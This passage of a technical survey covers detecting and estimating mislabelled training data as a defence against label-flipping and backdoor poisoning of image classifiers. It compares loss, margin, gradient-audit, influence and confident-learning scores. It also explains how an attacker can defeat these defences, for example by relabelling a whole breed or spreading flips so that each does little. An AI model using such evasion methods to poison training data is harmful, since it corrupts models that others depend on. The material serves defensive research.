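| CIFAR-10, paired | 20% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 20% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, paired | 20% | 49.3% | 22.2% | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 33.9% | 23.9% | 23.8% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 15.8% | 13.1% | 12.8% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
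| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 43.8% | 37.7% | 33.4% | 35.1% |

The average margin does best under symmetric noise, and the mismatch count does very well under paired noise. The method in the last column averages the network's probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin. Its score is never far from the best, and Pickler and colleagues recommend it when the defender doesn't know what kind of noise to expect.

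The loss does badly under paired noise because it depends only on the given label's probability, not on how the rest is distributed among the other classes. Suppose the given label has a probability of 20%, which makes the loss 1.61. If one other class has the remaining 80%, the label is probably wrong, and the margin is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If eight other classes have 10% each, the image is probably just hard, and the margin is ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69.

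Late stopping missed between 12% and 47% of wrong labels on the image datasets. Predictions fluctuate during training, so one accidental match can decide the score. Scoring each example with a network that had not trained on it usually made the margin scores worse, perhaps because each network trained on less data.

Pickler and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on separate, equally noisy data peaked, usually before the network had memorised many wrong labels. This helps explain why the final loss still detected errors fairly well on CIFAR-10. On a table of human movement data, where the network had memorised many of the errors, the final loss missed 33.9% of them, compared with 5.5% for the loss averaged over training.

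None of these settings includes an attacker. Paired noise resembles FLIP's relabelling of trucks as deer, but in FLIP the attacker also chooses which trucks to relabel. FLIP needs far fewer wrong labels than any setting in the table has, and even with 9% of labels wrong, the best score missed almost a quarter of the errors. In one class of Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs, 1,185 labels were wrong and 149 were right, and most detectors did no better than guessing.

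### After the network has memorised the wrong labels

Someone who takes over a trained model and its training data may have no record of the early epochs. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using the worst labels of CIFAR-10N. They trained two pretrained image networks for 40 epochs, until the networks predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. The AUROC of the loss for detecting wrong labels fell from 0.98 after two epochs to about 0.75 after 40.

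Their *label-swap audit* looks at which weights an example would change rather than by how much. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the example's loss with respect to the weights in certain layers of the network's last four blocks. Take the absolute values and divide them by their sum. The result, |g|/‖g‖₁, is the *gradient allocation*.
2. Average the allocations of all examples that carry the same label, leaving out the example under examination.
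3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation, and recompute the allocation as if the example had that class as its label.
4. For each of the two labels, take the similarity to that class's average and subtract the highest similarity to any other class's average. Flag the example if this difference is larger for the new label.

Photograph A from the first section shows a dog but is labelled "cat". Under "cat", its allocation might have a similarity of 0.70 to the cat average and 0.66 to the dog average, a difference of 0.04. Under "dog", the similarities might be 0.85 to the dog average and 0.62 to the cat average, a difference of 0.23. The audit would flag A because the difference is larger under "dog", even though its original allocation was slightly closer to the cat average. The rule needs no cut-off because it compares two numbers for the same example.

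The division in the first step removes the effect of the network's confidence. Let f_c be the raw output for class c, p_c its probability and y the label. The gradient of the loss is

∇ℓ = Σ_c p_c ∇f_c − ∇f_y = −(1 − p_y) [∇f_y − Σ_{c≠y} (p_c/(1 − p_y)) ∇f_c].

As the network memorises the label, p_y approaches 1 and the factor 1 − p_y approaches 0. The factor shrinks 500-fold between p_y = 0.5 and p_y = 0.999, which makes the size of the gradient uninformative. But it multiplies every entry of the gradient equally, so it cancels when the audit divides by the sum.

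Training changes the expression in brackets too, so the evidence that it stays informative comes from experiments rather than from the cancellation. Each entry of a weight's gradient combines a signal from the image with an error signal from the label. A dog labelled "cat" therefore produces a mixture that matches neither class well. The image signals in earlier layers seem to change less during memorisation than those at the end of the network. When Li, Fan and colleagues used only the final classification layer, the average AUROC over 11 noisy datasets fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 after 40. With the four blocks, it was still 0.958 after 40 epochs.

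On the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, the audit separated wrong from right labels after memorisation with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. By then, the AUROCs of the loss, gradient size and self-influence (a related score explained below) had fallen to between 0.73 and 0.76. With one of the two networks, the audit flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of its flags were correct. With the other, it flagged 61%, and 98% of its flags were correct. Auditing 5,000 examples took less than half a minute.

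The audit is worse at finding errors between similar classes. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, one network's audit found 28% of the errors between closely related classes, such as two kinds of tree, and 54% of the others. An attacker could exploit this by choosing similar classes. On text, the average AUROC was only 0.723, though the other scores computed from the final model reached at most 0.58. Li, Fan and colleagues tested the audit on human, web and artificial errors, but not on flips that an attacker had optimised.

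A defender who controls the training should save an early checkpoint, because the plain loss after two epochs separated these labels better than the audit did after 40.

### Measuring what an example changes in the model

The older approach checks whether a model gets worse when it learns from an example. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed *Reject on Negative Impact*, a defence for the SpamBayes filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. For each new message, they drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trained the filter with and without the new message, and compared its mistakes on the validation set. They repeated this five times and averaged the differences.

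Adding an attack message full of dictionary words to the training set reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by an average of at least 6.8, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every attack message without a false alarm. The effects were this large because each message was added to a training set of only 20, and the attack messages contained tens of thousands of words. A single flipped label among 50,000 photographs has far less effect.

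The method failed when the attacker wanted the filter to block one particular future message. Training on the attack messages barely reduced the filter's accuracy on the validation set, so the attack messages looked normal. A backdoor also evades the method, because validation images don't contain the trigger.

*Leave-one-out retraining* removes one example at a time from the full dataset. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by snout length, with a threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. The training set has cats at 1, 2 and 3 cm, dogs at 7, 8 and 9 cm, and a dog at 10 cm labeled "cat". The cat average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 10)/4 = 4 and the dog average is 8, so the threshold is 6. On four trusted animals (cats at 2 and 4 cm, dogs at 5.5 and 8 cm), the classifier mistakes the 5.5 cm dog for a cat.

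Without the mislabelled dog, the cat average is 2, the threshold is 5, and all four trusted animals are classified correctly. Removing any other training example leaves the threshold above 5.5, so the error remains. Leave-one-out retraining therefore identifies the wrong label, but it requires one training run per example. Li, Fan and colleagues needed roughly six minutes for a ten-epoch run on CIFAR images. At that rate, a dataset of 50,000 images would take about 208 days on one machine.

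*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Let θ be the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples, and H the matrix of second derivatives of that average. Removing example i leaves a gradient of −∇ℓ_i/n at the old weights. One Newton step from there moves the weights by H⁻¹∇ℓ_i/n, which changes the loss on a trusted example by about

∇ℓ_trustedᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i / n.

A negative value means that removing the example should help. The approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but this is often untrue of deep networks. H is also very large. The small CIFAR-10 network that Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak used has about 270,000 weights, so its H has about 73 billion entries.

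*TracIn* avoids H by using checkpoints saved during training. A gradient step of size η on example i lowers the loss on example j by about η∇ℓ_i·∇ℓ_j, and TracIn adds up these estimates over the checkpoints. If i and j are the same example, the sum is its *self-influence*, which estimates how much training on the example reduces its own loss. Computing self-influence requires no trusted data. It tends to be high for wrong labels because few other examples help the network fit them.

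At a single checkpoint, self-influence is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which contains the factor (1 − p_y)², where p_y is the probability the model gives to the example's label. At p_y = 0.99 that factor is 1/10,000, so self-influence, like the loss, stops revealing wrong labels once the model has memorised them. Over 22 noisy settings, Li, Fan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.827 for self-influence in the final model, 0.935 for TracIn with five checkpoints and 0.949 for the label-swap audit. The gap between TracIn and the audit was not statistically significant, but on CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels changed to one similar class, TracIn scored 0.709 and the audit 0.935.

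### Flips that act only together

An attacker rarely depends on one label. Suppose the snout data contain a second dog at 10 cm with the label "cat":

| Mislabelled dogs | Cat average | Threshold | Trusted dog at 5.5 cm | Trusted dog at 6.3 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | right | right |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | wrong | right |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.6 | wrong | wrong |

If the trusted set contains the dog at 5.5 cm, removing one mislabelled dog doesn't correct the error, because the other still keeps the threshold too high. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives both a score of zero. Reject on Negative Impact fails if the trusted set instead contains the dog at 6.3 cm. Adding either mislabelled dog to clean data causes no error, so the defender accepts both, but the two together cause an error.

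The same thing happens on a larger scale when an attacker flips 60 of 100 dachshund labels. Removing any one flipped example still leaves 59 labels for "cat" against 40 for "dog". In the FLIP attack, hundreds of flips each contribute a little to the backdoor.

Influence functions and TracIn estimate how much each training example changes the loss. This is more sensitive than counting errors, because a mislabelled example can move the decision threshold without changing any prediction. But when an attack's effect is spread over 1,000 flipped labels, each label's contribution can be smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. The defender also needs a trusted example that the attack affects, which for a backdoor means an input containing the trigger.

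*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) examines groups of examples rather than single examples. One group is *incompatible* with another if adding the first to the training pool doesn't improve accuracy on the second. A group's *expansion error* measures how well the group supports itself. It is the error on the whole group after training on a random part of it, such as a quarter.

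Suppose a dataset consists of clean and poisoned parts, and no subset of one part helps the network learn any subset of the other. Jin and colleagues prove that among the subsets with the lowest expansion error, the smallest is entirely clean or entirely poisoned, because removing incompatible examples from a mixed group does not make the rest harder to learn. A defender could find such a subset, set it aside and repeat until no examples are left.

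Searching all subsets would take far too long, so the algorithm approximates the search. It trains on a random part of the current subset, computes the loss of every example in the dataset, and keeps the share with the lowest losses. It repeats these steps, keeping a smaller share each time. It then sets the final subset aside and starts again with the remaining data. To decide which subsets are clean, it trains one model on each. A model votes for another subset if its predictions match the labels of more than half of that subset's examples, and models trained on larger subsets get more votes. The method assumes that more than half of the data are clean.

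In tests on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs, this reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios, while lowering accuracy by at most about 2%. Jin and colleagues did not test label-only attacks; all their attacks altered images, and most also changed labels. The vote might catch relabelled dachshunds, because models trained on other dogs would probably classify them as dogs. It is less clear whether it would catch FLIP, whose relabelled images share no trigger and may not support one another enough to form a group.

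### Right labels that look wrong, and triggers that look right

Almost all these scores are less reliable on rare examples. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, distinguish regions of the data by how many examples they contain and how far the labels agree. In a region with many examples, nearly all with the same label, a different label is probably wrong. If a region has only a few examples and their labels disagree, we can't tell from the data whether one of them is an error or a valuable exception. Such exceptions can account for the last few percentage points of accuracy, and they often come from underrepresented groups. The study doesn't cover poisoning attacks.

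The timing of the audit makes this problem worse. Li, Fan and colleagues audited a network trained on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which they treated as correct. After two epochs, the audit flagged 9.0% of the examples, including 65% of the images that the network still misclassified and 3.6% of the others. After 40 epochs, it flagged 1.0%. Longer training lets the network learn hard examples, but the network also learns wrong labels during that time.

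Some methods strengthen the early signal by training less on examples that fit badly. After one epoch of ordinary training, one loss function that Pellegrino and colleagues tested ignores any example whose label the network gives a probability below a cut-off. It improved detection of random and human errors in nearly all their comparisons. But if the network hasn't learned a rare breed after one epoch, correctly labelled examples of that breed also fall below the cut-off, and the network then has little chance to learn it.

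Annotators also make more honest mistakes on hard images. Li, Fan and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 in which each image's label came from one randomly chosen annotator. Images for which fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class had 62% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the right ones. After memorisation, the audit found 11% to 18% of the wrong labels on these images and 39% of those on the others.

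A conventional backdoor can reverse the score's ranking. Suppose 500 training images carry the same bright patch and the label "deer". All 500 push the same weights in the same direction, so the network may learn to associate the patch with "deer" before it learns what real deer look like. The poisoned examples then have unusually low loss early in training, so a detector that flags high losses ranks them among the least suspicious, and its AUROC for these examples falls below 0.5.

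Reversing the score isn't a general solution, because isolated wrong labels still have high losses and easy, correctly labelled images also have low ones. The clustering method of Jin and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem. Its search for low losses may select the patched images first, but models trained on the other subsets still vote on whether those images' labels are plausible, so a low loss alone doesn't mark an image as clean.

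## Estimating how many labels are wrong

A suspicion score ranks labels but doesn't show how many are wrong. A defender could use an estimate of that number to decide whether to accept a delivery of labels and how many to recheck. The estimate is easiest to make under random noise, where a classifier's disagreements with the labels follow a simple formula.

### Disagreement under random noise

Recall from the first section that a classifier with true error r disagrees with randomly flipped labels at the rate

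ρ + (1 − 2ρ)r.

If the true rule is among the candidates, the lowest disagreement rate is therefore an estimate of ρ.

If ρ is 10% and the best candidate has an error r of 5%, the defender measures a disagreement rate d of 14%, which overestimates ρ. The defender can correct this by estimating r from trusted data and solving the formula for ρ, which gives ρ = (d − r)/(1 − 2r). In this example, (14% − 5%)/90% = 10%.

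Sampling error matters more here than in an audit because the defender picks the lowest of many measured rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring 1,000 candidates to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 53,000 labels. An audit with the same accuracy takes about 18,400 labels, but experts have to check each one.

### Finding a safe upper bound

Many learning methods need only an upper bound on ρ, which takes far fewer labels. Diochnos describes a procedure by Angluin and Laird that tries the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each halving the distance to one half. Round k works as follows:

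1. Set the guess to ½ − 2^−(k+1).
2. Draw at least 2^(2k+3) ln(2^(k+1)|H|/δ) new labelled examples, where |H| is the number of candidates and δ the permitted chance of failure.
3. Find the lowest disagreement rate of any candidate. If it is below the guess minus 2^−(k+2), stop and return the guess. Otherwise go to the next round.

For 1,000 candidates and δ = 5%, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Guess | Stop if the lowest disagreement is below | New examples |
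|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 362 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 1,534 |
| 3 | 43.75% | 40.6% | 6,491 |

The procedure will usually stop in the first round and return 25% when ρ = 10%, and return 37.5% when ρ = 30%. The samples are large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured rate is within 2^−(k+2) of the true one. When the rates are this accurate and the guess is below ρ, every candidate stays above the cut-off and the procedure continues. The bound also holds when no candidate is perfect, because imperfect candidates disagree even more often.

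Apart from a logarithmic factor, the total number of labels the procedure needs grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 1.6 at ρ = 10%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%. The procedure has to distinguish ρ from one half, and halving the distance between them quadruples the number of labels required. Diochnos also proves that the bound's distance from one half is at least a quarter of ρ's distance, so using the bound in place of ρ multiplies the number of examples ERM needs by at most 16.

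### Confident learning

A deep network can memorise every label, so its lowest disagreement on the training data is zero whatever ρ is. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, avoid this by using *out-of-sample* probabilities, which come from a model that did not train on the example in question. Their method counts errors separately for each pair of classes:

1. Divide the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and apply it to the fourth. Repeat this for each part, so that every example gets a probability for every class.
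2. For each class j, average the probability of j over all examples labelled j. This average is the threshold t_j.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and take the most probable one as the likely true class. Count the example in a table, in the row of its given label and the column of its likely true class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out.
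4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples with that label. The share of the table where the two classes differ is the estimate of ρ.

In an invented example with ten photographs, five are labeled "dog", and the models give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.15 for "dog", so the "dog" threshold is 0.75. The other five are labeled "cat" and have probabilities of 0.70, 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 for "cat", so the "cat" threshold is 0.50.

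| Given label | Likely dog | Likely cat | Left out | Dog and cat after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 and 1 |
| cat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 and 3.75 |

The estimate of ρ is (1 + 1.25)/10, or 22.5%. Taking the most probable class as the true one would give 30%, because it would also count the cat label with a probability of 0.40 as wrong. The models give cat labels lower probabilities in general, so 0.40 is weak evidence of an error, and the thresholds account for this.

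How the classes are defined can determine whether an entry in the table is an error. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet images of missiles were labeled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these labels are imprecise rather than false.

### When the count is exact

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels, and estimates the table correctly up to rounding, under these conditions:

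- The chance of a flip depends only on the true class, and labels flip independently.
- For each true class, the right label is more common than any wrong one. Each label is also more common among members of its own class than among members of any other.
- The predicted probabilities are ideal, meaning that they equal the label frequencies for the example's true class.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dogs and cats, and annotators mislabel 10% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. An ideal model gives every dog a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and every cat a probability of 0.8 for "cat". The thresholds are then 0.773 for "dog" and 0.722 for "cat". Every example reaches only the threshold for its true class, whatever its label, so the method finds all the errors and correctly estimates ρ as 15%.

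A second theorem allows the probabilities to be wrong for every example, as long as they stay on the same side of each threshold and no example reaches two thresholds. In the example, the method still recognises a dog if the predicted probability of "dog" falls from 0.9 to 0.78. This condition comes close to assuming the result, because a model that meets it already separates the true classes. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given network meets it. Cross-validation prevents a network from memorising the label under examination, but the network can still memorise other wrong labels. Pellegrino and colleagues point out that memorising them makes the network's probabilities less useful for finding errors.

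The assumption that flips depend only on the class is also doubtful for human annotators. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) tested it on CIFAR-10N, the version of CIFAR-10 with human labels, and found at the 5% significance level that errors also depend on the image for every class except cars.

### Why a good detector can miscount

Any detector that flags labels also gives a *reading*, the share of the dataset that it flags. Li, Fan and colleagues relate the reading to the detector's quality with an identity:

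reading = ρ × recall / precision.

A detector's reading is the share of labels it flags, and ρ is the share of labels that are wrong. The wrong labels it flags make up a share of the dataset equal to both reading × precision and ρ × recall, so the reading equals ρ × recall / precision. In the first section's example, three of the ten photographs had wrong labels, and the detector flagged four photographs, including two of those three. Its recall was 2/3 and its precision was 1/2, so its reading was 0.3 × (2/3)/(1/2), or 40%.

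An estimate based on the number of flagged labels is correct when recall equals precision, even if both are low. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with labels from the web, confident learning estimated that 19.8% of the labels were wrong, and the true figure was 19.2%. Only 46% of its flags were correct, so it missed about half the errors and flagged a similar number of correct labels.

A detector that ranks labels well can still give a poor estimate of how many are wrong. If it flags 90% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones, it flags 7.55% of all labels when ρ is 3%. A defender who knows both rates can correct this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the two rates, which here gives (7.55% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) = 3%. The defender could measure the rates by flipping some trusted labels at random, but the detector may catch random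 flips more easily than an attacker's.

The identity also gives a lower bound on ρ that needs no assumption about the attack. Recall is at most 100%, so ρ is at least reading × precision. Suppose a detector flags 8% of the labels, and experts find that 90 of 100 randomly chosen flagged labels are wrong. Then at least about 7.2% of the dataset's labels are wrong, subject to sampling error in the experts' check.

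### Readings before and after memorisation

Li, Fan and colleagues compared several measures on 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The table shows results for a pretrained vision transformer, a type of image network, averaged over five runs. "Disagreement" is the share of examples where the network's prediction differs from the label. The label-swap audit is the gradient-based method from the previous section. Confident learning used four additional networks, each trained for ten epochs.

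| Labels | Truly wrong | Disagreement, epoch 2 | Audit, epoch 2 | Disagreement, epoch 40 | Audit, epoch 40 | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Majority of three annotators | 8.3% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| One annotator | 16.5% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 0.1% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Random flips | 20.3% | 22.0% | 21.8% | 0.2% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
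| Worst of three annotators | 39.4% | 39.5% | 38.8% | 0.6% | 28.9% | 34.3% |
| Random flips | 58.4% | 61.0% | 59.2% | 1.9% | 54.8% | 54.9% |

After two epochs, the audit's estimate was within 1.5 percentage points of the true error rate at every noise level, and the plain disagreement rate was almost as accurate. After 40 epochs, the network had memorised the wrong labels and the disagreement rate was between 0% and 2%, even when more than half the labels were wrong. The audit's estimate was still 54% to 96% of the true rate. Its flags were at least 93% correct on average in each of these noisy settings, so its estimate was a lower bound.

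The early estimates were much less accurate on harder datasets. With 19.7% of the CIFAR-100 labels flipped at random, the audit estimated 27.6% after two epochs. On Food-101N it estimated 36.1% when the true figure was 19.2%, because the network had not yet learned many of the correct labels and the audit flagged those too. The network's accuracy on its training labels helps to show whether an estimate is too high or too low. On Food-101N, the network predicted only about 65% of these labels after two epochs, so the estimate was likely to be too high. Once the network predicts nearly all of them, the estimate is likely to be too low.

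The lower bound can fail as well. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a language model on pairs of questions, with 38.8% of the labels wrong. In five runs that differed only in random seed, the audit's readings were 2.3%, 46.7%, 39.2%, 3.6% and 33.8%. With the same model on news articles, where 37.4% of the labels were wrong, the audit's readings were 1% or less in every run. A defender who expected the reading to be roughly right would have accepted that dataset.

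Counting how often a network disagrees with the labels of held-out examples avoids memorisation, but the count includes the network's own mistakes, as the formula for random noise predicts. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement rate exceeded the true rate of wrong labels by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. When Li, Fan and colleagues added visual noise to the held-out images, the excess rose to between 13 and 19 points, although no label had changed. A new camera could have a similar effect, so a higher disagreement rate in a new batch doesn't necessarily mean that its labels are worse.

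### Testing for any noise at all

Sometimes the defender only wants to know whether ρ is above zero. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, developed a test for a related question, whether the flip rates of two classes differ. Let α be the flip rate for dogs and β the rate for cats. If a type of image truly shows a dog with probability η, the share of such images labelled "dog" is

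(1 − α − β)η + β.

The test uses images that an expert could not classify at all, so η = ½ and the share is (1 − α + β)/2. This share is 50% if the flip rates are equal, but 40% if annotators mislabel 20% of dogs and no cats. The defender fits a logistic regression to the labels, uses it to estimate the share for these images, and rejects equal flip rates if the estimate is more than about two standard errors from 50%.

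Passing this test does not show that the labels are clean. If annotators mislabel 20% of dogs and 20% of cats, the share is still 50%, as it would be with no errors. The null hypothesis is equal flip rates because these do little harm to many learning methods, while unequal rates bias them. In simulations, the test detected unequal rates more often with more training data, a larger difference between the rates or more of the ambiguous images. The test also assumes that logistic regression describes the data correctly. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2023) replaces logistic regression with a more flexible model and recommends it whenever that assumption is in doubt, though the new model converges more slowly and its estimates are biased.

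Anchor points, described earlier as inputs whose class is certain, allow a direct test of the hypothesis that no labels are wrong, because a single wrong label among them rejects it. If 5% of dog labels are wrong, a set of 59 photographs that certainly show dogs has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. A defender could mix such photographs into the work sent to annotators, but colluding annotators who recognise them can label them correctly and flip the labels on other photographs.

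Testing each label separately gives a count of suspect labels, but some correct labels will be rejected by chance. *A statistical Testing Procedure for Validating Class Labels* (2020) takes "this label is correct" as the null hypothesis for each example and rejects it when a binomial statistic is too small. If each test has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct label, a set of 50,000 correct labels would produce about 2,500 rejections, so a count below that is little evidence that any labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues also warn that in tests based on distances between examples, a large number of wrong labels can bias the comparison.

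### Estimating the damage instead

*Poison is Not Traceless* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) presents DIVA, a detector that estimates how much an attack has hurt a classifier rather than how many labels are wrong. DIVA compares the classifier's cross-validated accuracy on the suspect labels with an estimate of its accuracy on a hypothetical clean set. A successful attack can lower accuracy on clean data while leaving accuracy on the suspect labels high. In the example of the threshold moved from 0.50 to 0.53, a classifier fits every poisoned label but is right on only 97% of clean data.

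The defender has no clean set, so DIVA predicts the second accuracy from *complexity measures*, numbers that describe properties such as how much the classes overlap. Chang and colleagues poisoned other datasets at many rates and recorded these measures along with each classifier's accuracy on clean test data. A regression fitted to these records predicts the accuracy for a new dataset. DIVA raises an alarm if the gap between the two accuracies exceeds a limit, for example 4.5 points for a classifier with 90% accuracy.

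On ten real datasets, the prediction was typically off by 10 to 12 percentage points, more than twice that limit. DIVA's AUROC, here the chance that a poisoned dataset scores higher than a clean one, was 0.76 and 0.78 for two label-flipping attacks. For a third attack, which adds poisoned examples and often did little damage, the AUROC was 0.60.

Chang and colleagues also tested DIVA on synthetic datasets, with the limit set so that 98% of clean datasets passed. DIVA caught 12% of the datasets with 5% of their labels poisoned and 66% of those with 40% poisoned. Random noise caused many false alarms. When there was no attack, DIVA flagged 28% of datasets with 20% of their labels flipped at random and half of those with 40% flipped.

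The two-worlds argument applies to DIVA, because identical datasets have identical complexity measures and so get the same prediction. DIVA also cannot detect backdoors such as FLIP, because they reduce accuracy by far less than DIVA's typical error.

### How an attacker can bias the count

An attacker can manipulate every result computed from the suspect data alone. The moved threshold brings the lowest disagreement rate to zero, so the upper-bound procedure would return 25% in its first round. That bound is correct if the attacker can relabel only 3% of the inputs, but an attacker who can relabel 30% could move the threshold to 0.80 and get the same bound, which would then be too low. Flipping equal shares of both classes defeats the test for unequal flip rates.

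The dachshund attack can do the same to confident learning. Suppose half the photographs show dogs, dachshunds make up 10% of the set, and the attacker relabels 55% of the dachshunds as cats, which makes ρ 5.5%. A model that estimates label frequencies accurately gives each dachshund a probability of 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", and gives every other animal a probability of 1 for its correct class. The thresholds are then 0.96 for "cat" and 0.94 for "dog". Every dachshund falls below both thresholds, so the table leaves out all the dachshunds and the estimate of ρ is zero.

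More flipped labels can be harder to count, because as they accumulate in a region they increasingly agree with their neighbours. Chang and colleagues compared DIVA with a detector based on the nearest-neighbour relabelling of Paudice and colleagues, which flags a dataset if relabelling would change too many labels. On the synthetic datasets without random noise, this detector caught 48% of those with 20% of their labels poisoned but only 32% of those with 40% poisoned.

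An attacker can also raise the estimate by making correct labels look wrong, as the dachshund attack does, and the defender may then delete them. Experts checking a sample of the flagged labels would expose this by finding that many are correct.

A detector's ordinary errors can mask a small attack even if the attacker makes no effort to hide it. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the audit estimated after 40 epochs that 1.0% of labels were wrong, and confident learning estimated 4.6%. In a set of 50,000, 1% is 500 labels, as many as FLIP needed for a reliable backdoor with its corner patches. A detector could therefore give an estimate of about 1% from false alarms alone while missing all 500 flipped labels.

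An upper limit on ρ that holds against any label-flipping attack requires experts to recheck a random sample of the labels. The attacker chooses which labels to flip before the defender draws the sample, so the attacker can't avoid the labels that will be checked.

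## Choosing which labels to remove and what the choice guarantees

A defender who knows that about 3% of the labels are wrong still has to decide which ones to delete. A removal rule sets a cutoff in the ranking of suspicion scores and determines what happens to the labels above it. When wrong labels are rare, the choice of rule matters as much as the score, because most of the flagged labels are correct.

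### Rules for acting on a score

A fixed cut-off flags every label whose score exceeds it. For the nearest-neighbour detector, a cut-off of one half is easy to interpret, but most scores have an arbitrary scale that changes with the dataset, so the defender has to tune the cut-off, which requires trusted data. George and colleagues tried deleting from 0% to 90% of each dataset in steps of 10%, and chose the share that gave the retrained model the lowest loss on held-out data. This usually helped when the held-out labels were clean. When the held-out labels contained the same kinds of error as the training set, deleting nothing most often gave the lowest loss, because a model that had learned the errors also did well on labels with those errors.

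Deleting the N most suspicious labels sets in advance how much data is lost, but it also limits precision. If 1,500 labels are wrong and N is 5,000, at least 3,500 of the deleted labels are correct, however good the score is.

Removing the same share of labels from every class keeps a rare class from disappearing, but it works well only when errors are spread evenly across classes. In the FLIP attack on trucks, 1,209 of the 1,500 flips changed the label to "deer", so roughly 6,000 images carried that label. Deleting the most suspicious 3% of each class would remove fewer than 200 of those flips, even if the score ranked every flip first. On datasets without an attacker, George and colleagues found no consistent difference between filtering class by class and filtering everything at once.

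A stricter rule deletes a label only if several detectors flag it. If three detectors each caught 90% of wrong labels, wrongly flagged 5% of correct ones and erred independently, all three would flag 73% of the wrong labels and about six of every 50,000 correct ones. Real detectors tend to fail on the same hard examples, so the gain is smaller. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports that three detectors agreed on 7,598 suspect labels in a dataset of 870,514 Google Play apps, and that correcting those labels did not improve the model.

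The defender can also relabel the flagged examples, send them to experts, or keep the images and discard only their labels. The right choice depends on how many of the flags are correct.

### What rare errors do to precision

Take again a detector that catches 90% of wrong labels and raises a false alarm on 5% of right ones, applied to 50,000 examples:

| ρ | Wrong labels | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Precision |
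|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 2,425 | 36% |
| 1% | 500 | 450 | 2,475 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 45 | 2,498 | 1.8% |

The number of correct labels flagged hardly changes, because nearly all the labels are correct in every row. For half the flagged labels to be wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 2.8% at ρ = 3% and to 0.09% at ρ = 0.1%.

Deleting the flagged labels can still be reasonable at ρ = 3%, where it removes 5% of the good data and lowers the corrupted fraction to about 0.3%. At ρ = 0.1%, the defender deletes almost 2,500 good examples to remove 45 bad ones.

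Relabelling is riskier because each false alarm creates a new wrong label. At ρ = 3%, the 150 missed errors and 2,425 new ones add up to 2,575 wrong labels, more than the attacker made. At ρ = 0.1%, the total is about 2,500, fifty times the original number. Relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels only if precision is above 50%, and with more than two classes the replacement labels also have to be right.

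Paudice and colleagues limit mistaken relabelling with a confidence threshold, η. Their defence gives an example the most common label among its neighbours only if at least a fraction η of those neighbours have that label. Raising η preserves more correct labels but leaves more flipped labels in place. They expected mistakes mainly where the classes overlap, and expected them to affect both classes about equally, which does less harm than errors in one direction. They designed the rule for flips far from the boundary between classes, and left for future work attackers who try to avoid detection or coordinate their flips.

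If experts review the flagged labels before any are removed, false alarms take up the experts' time instead of removing good data. At ρ = 3%, experts find one wrong label for every 2.8 flagged labels they check, compared with one in 33 for labels drawn at random. At ρ = 0.1%, the detector's precision is only 1.8%, but it still reduces the number of labels experts check per wrong label found from 1,000 to 57.

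### What an AUROC guarantees

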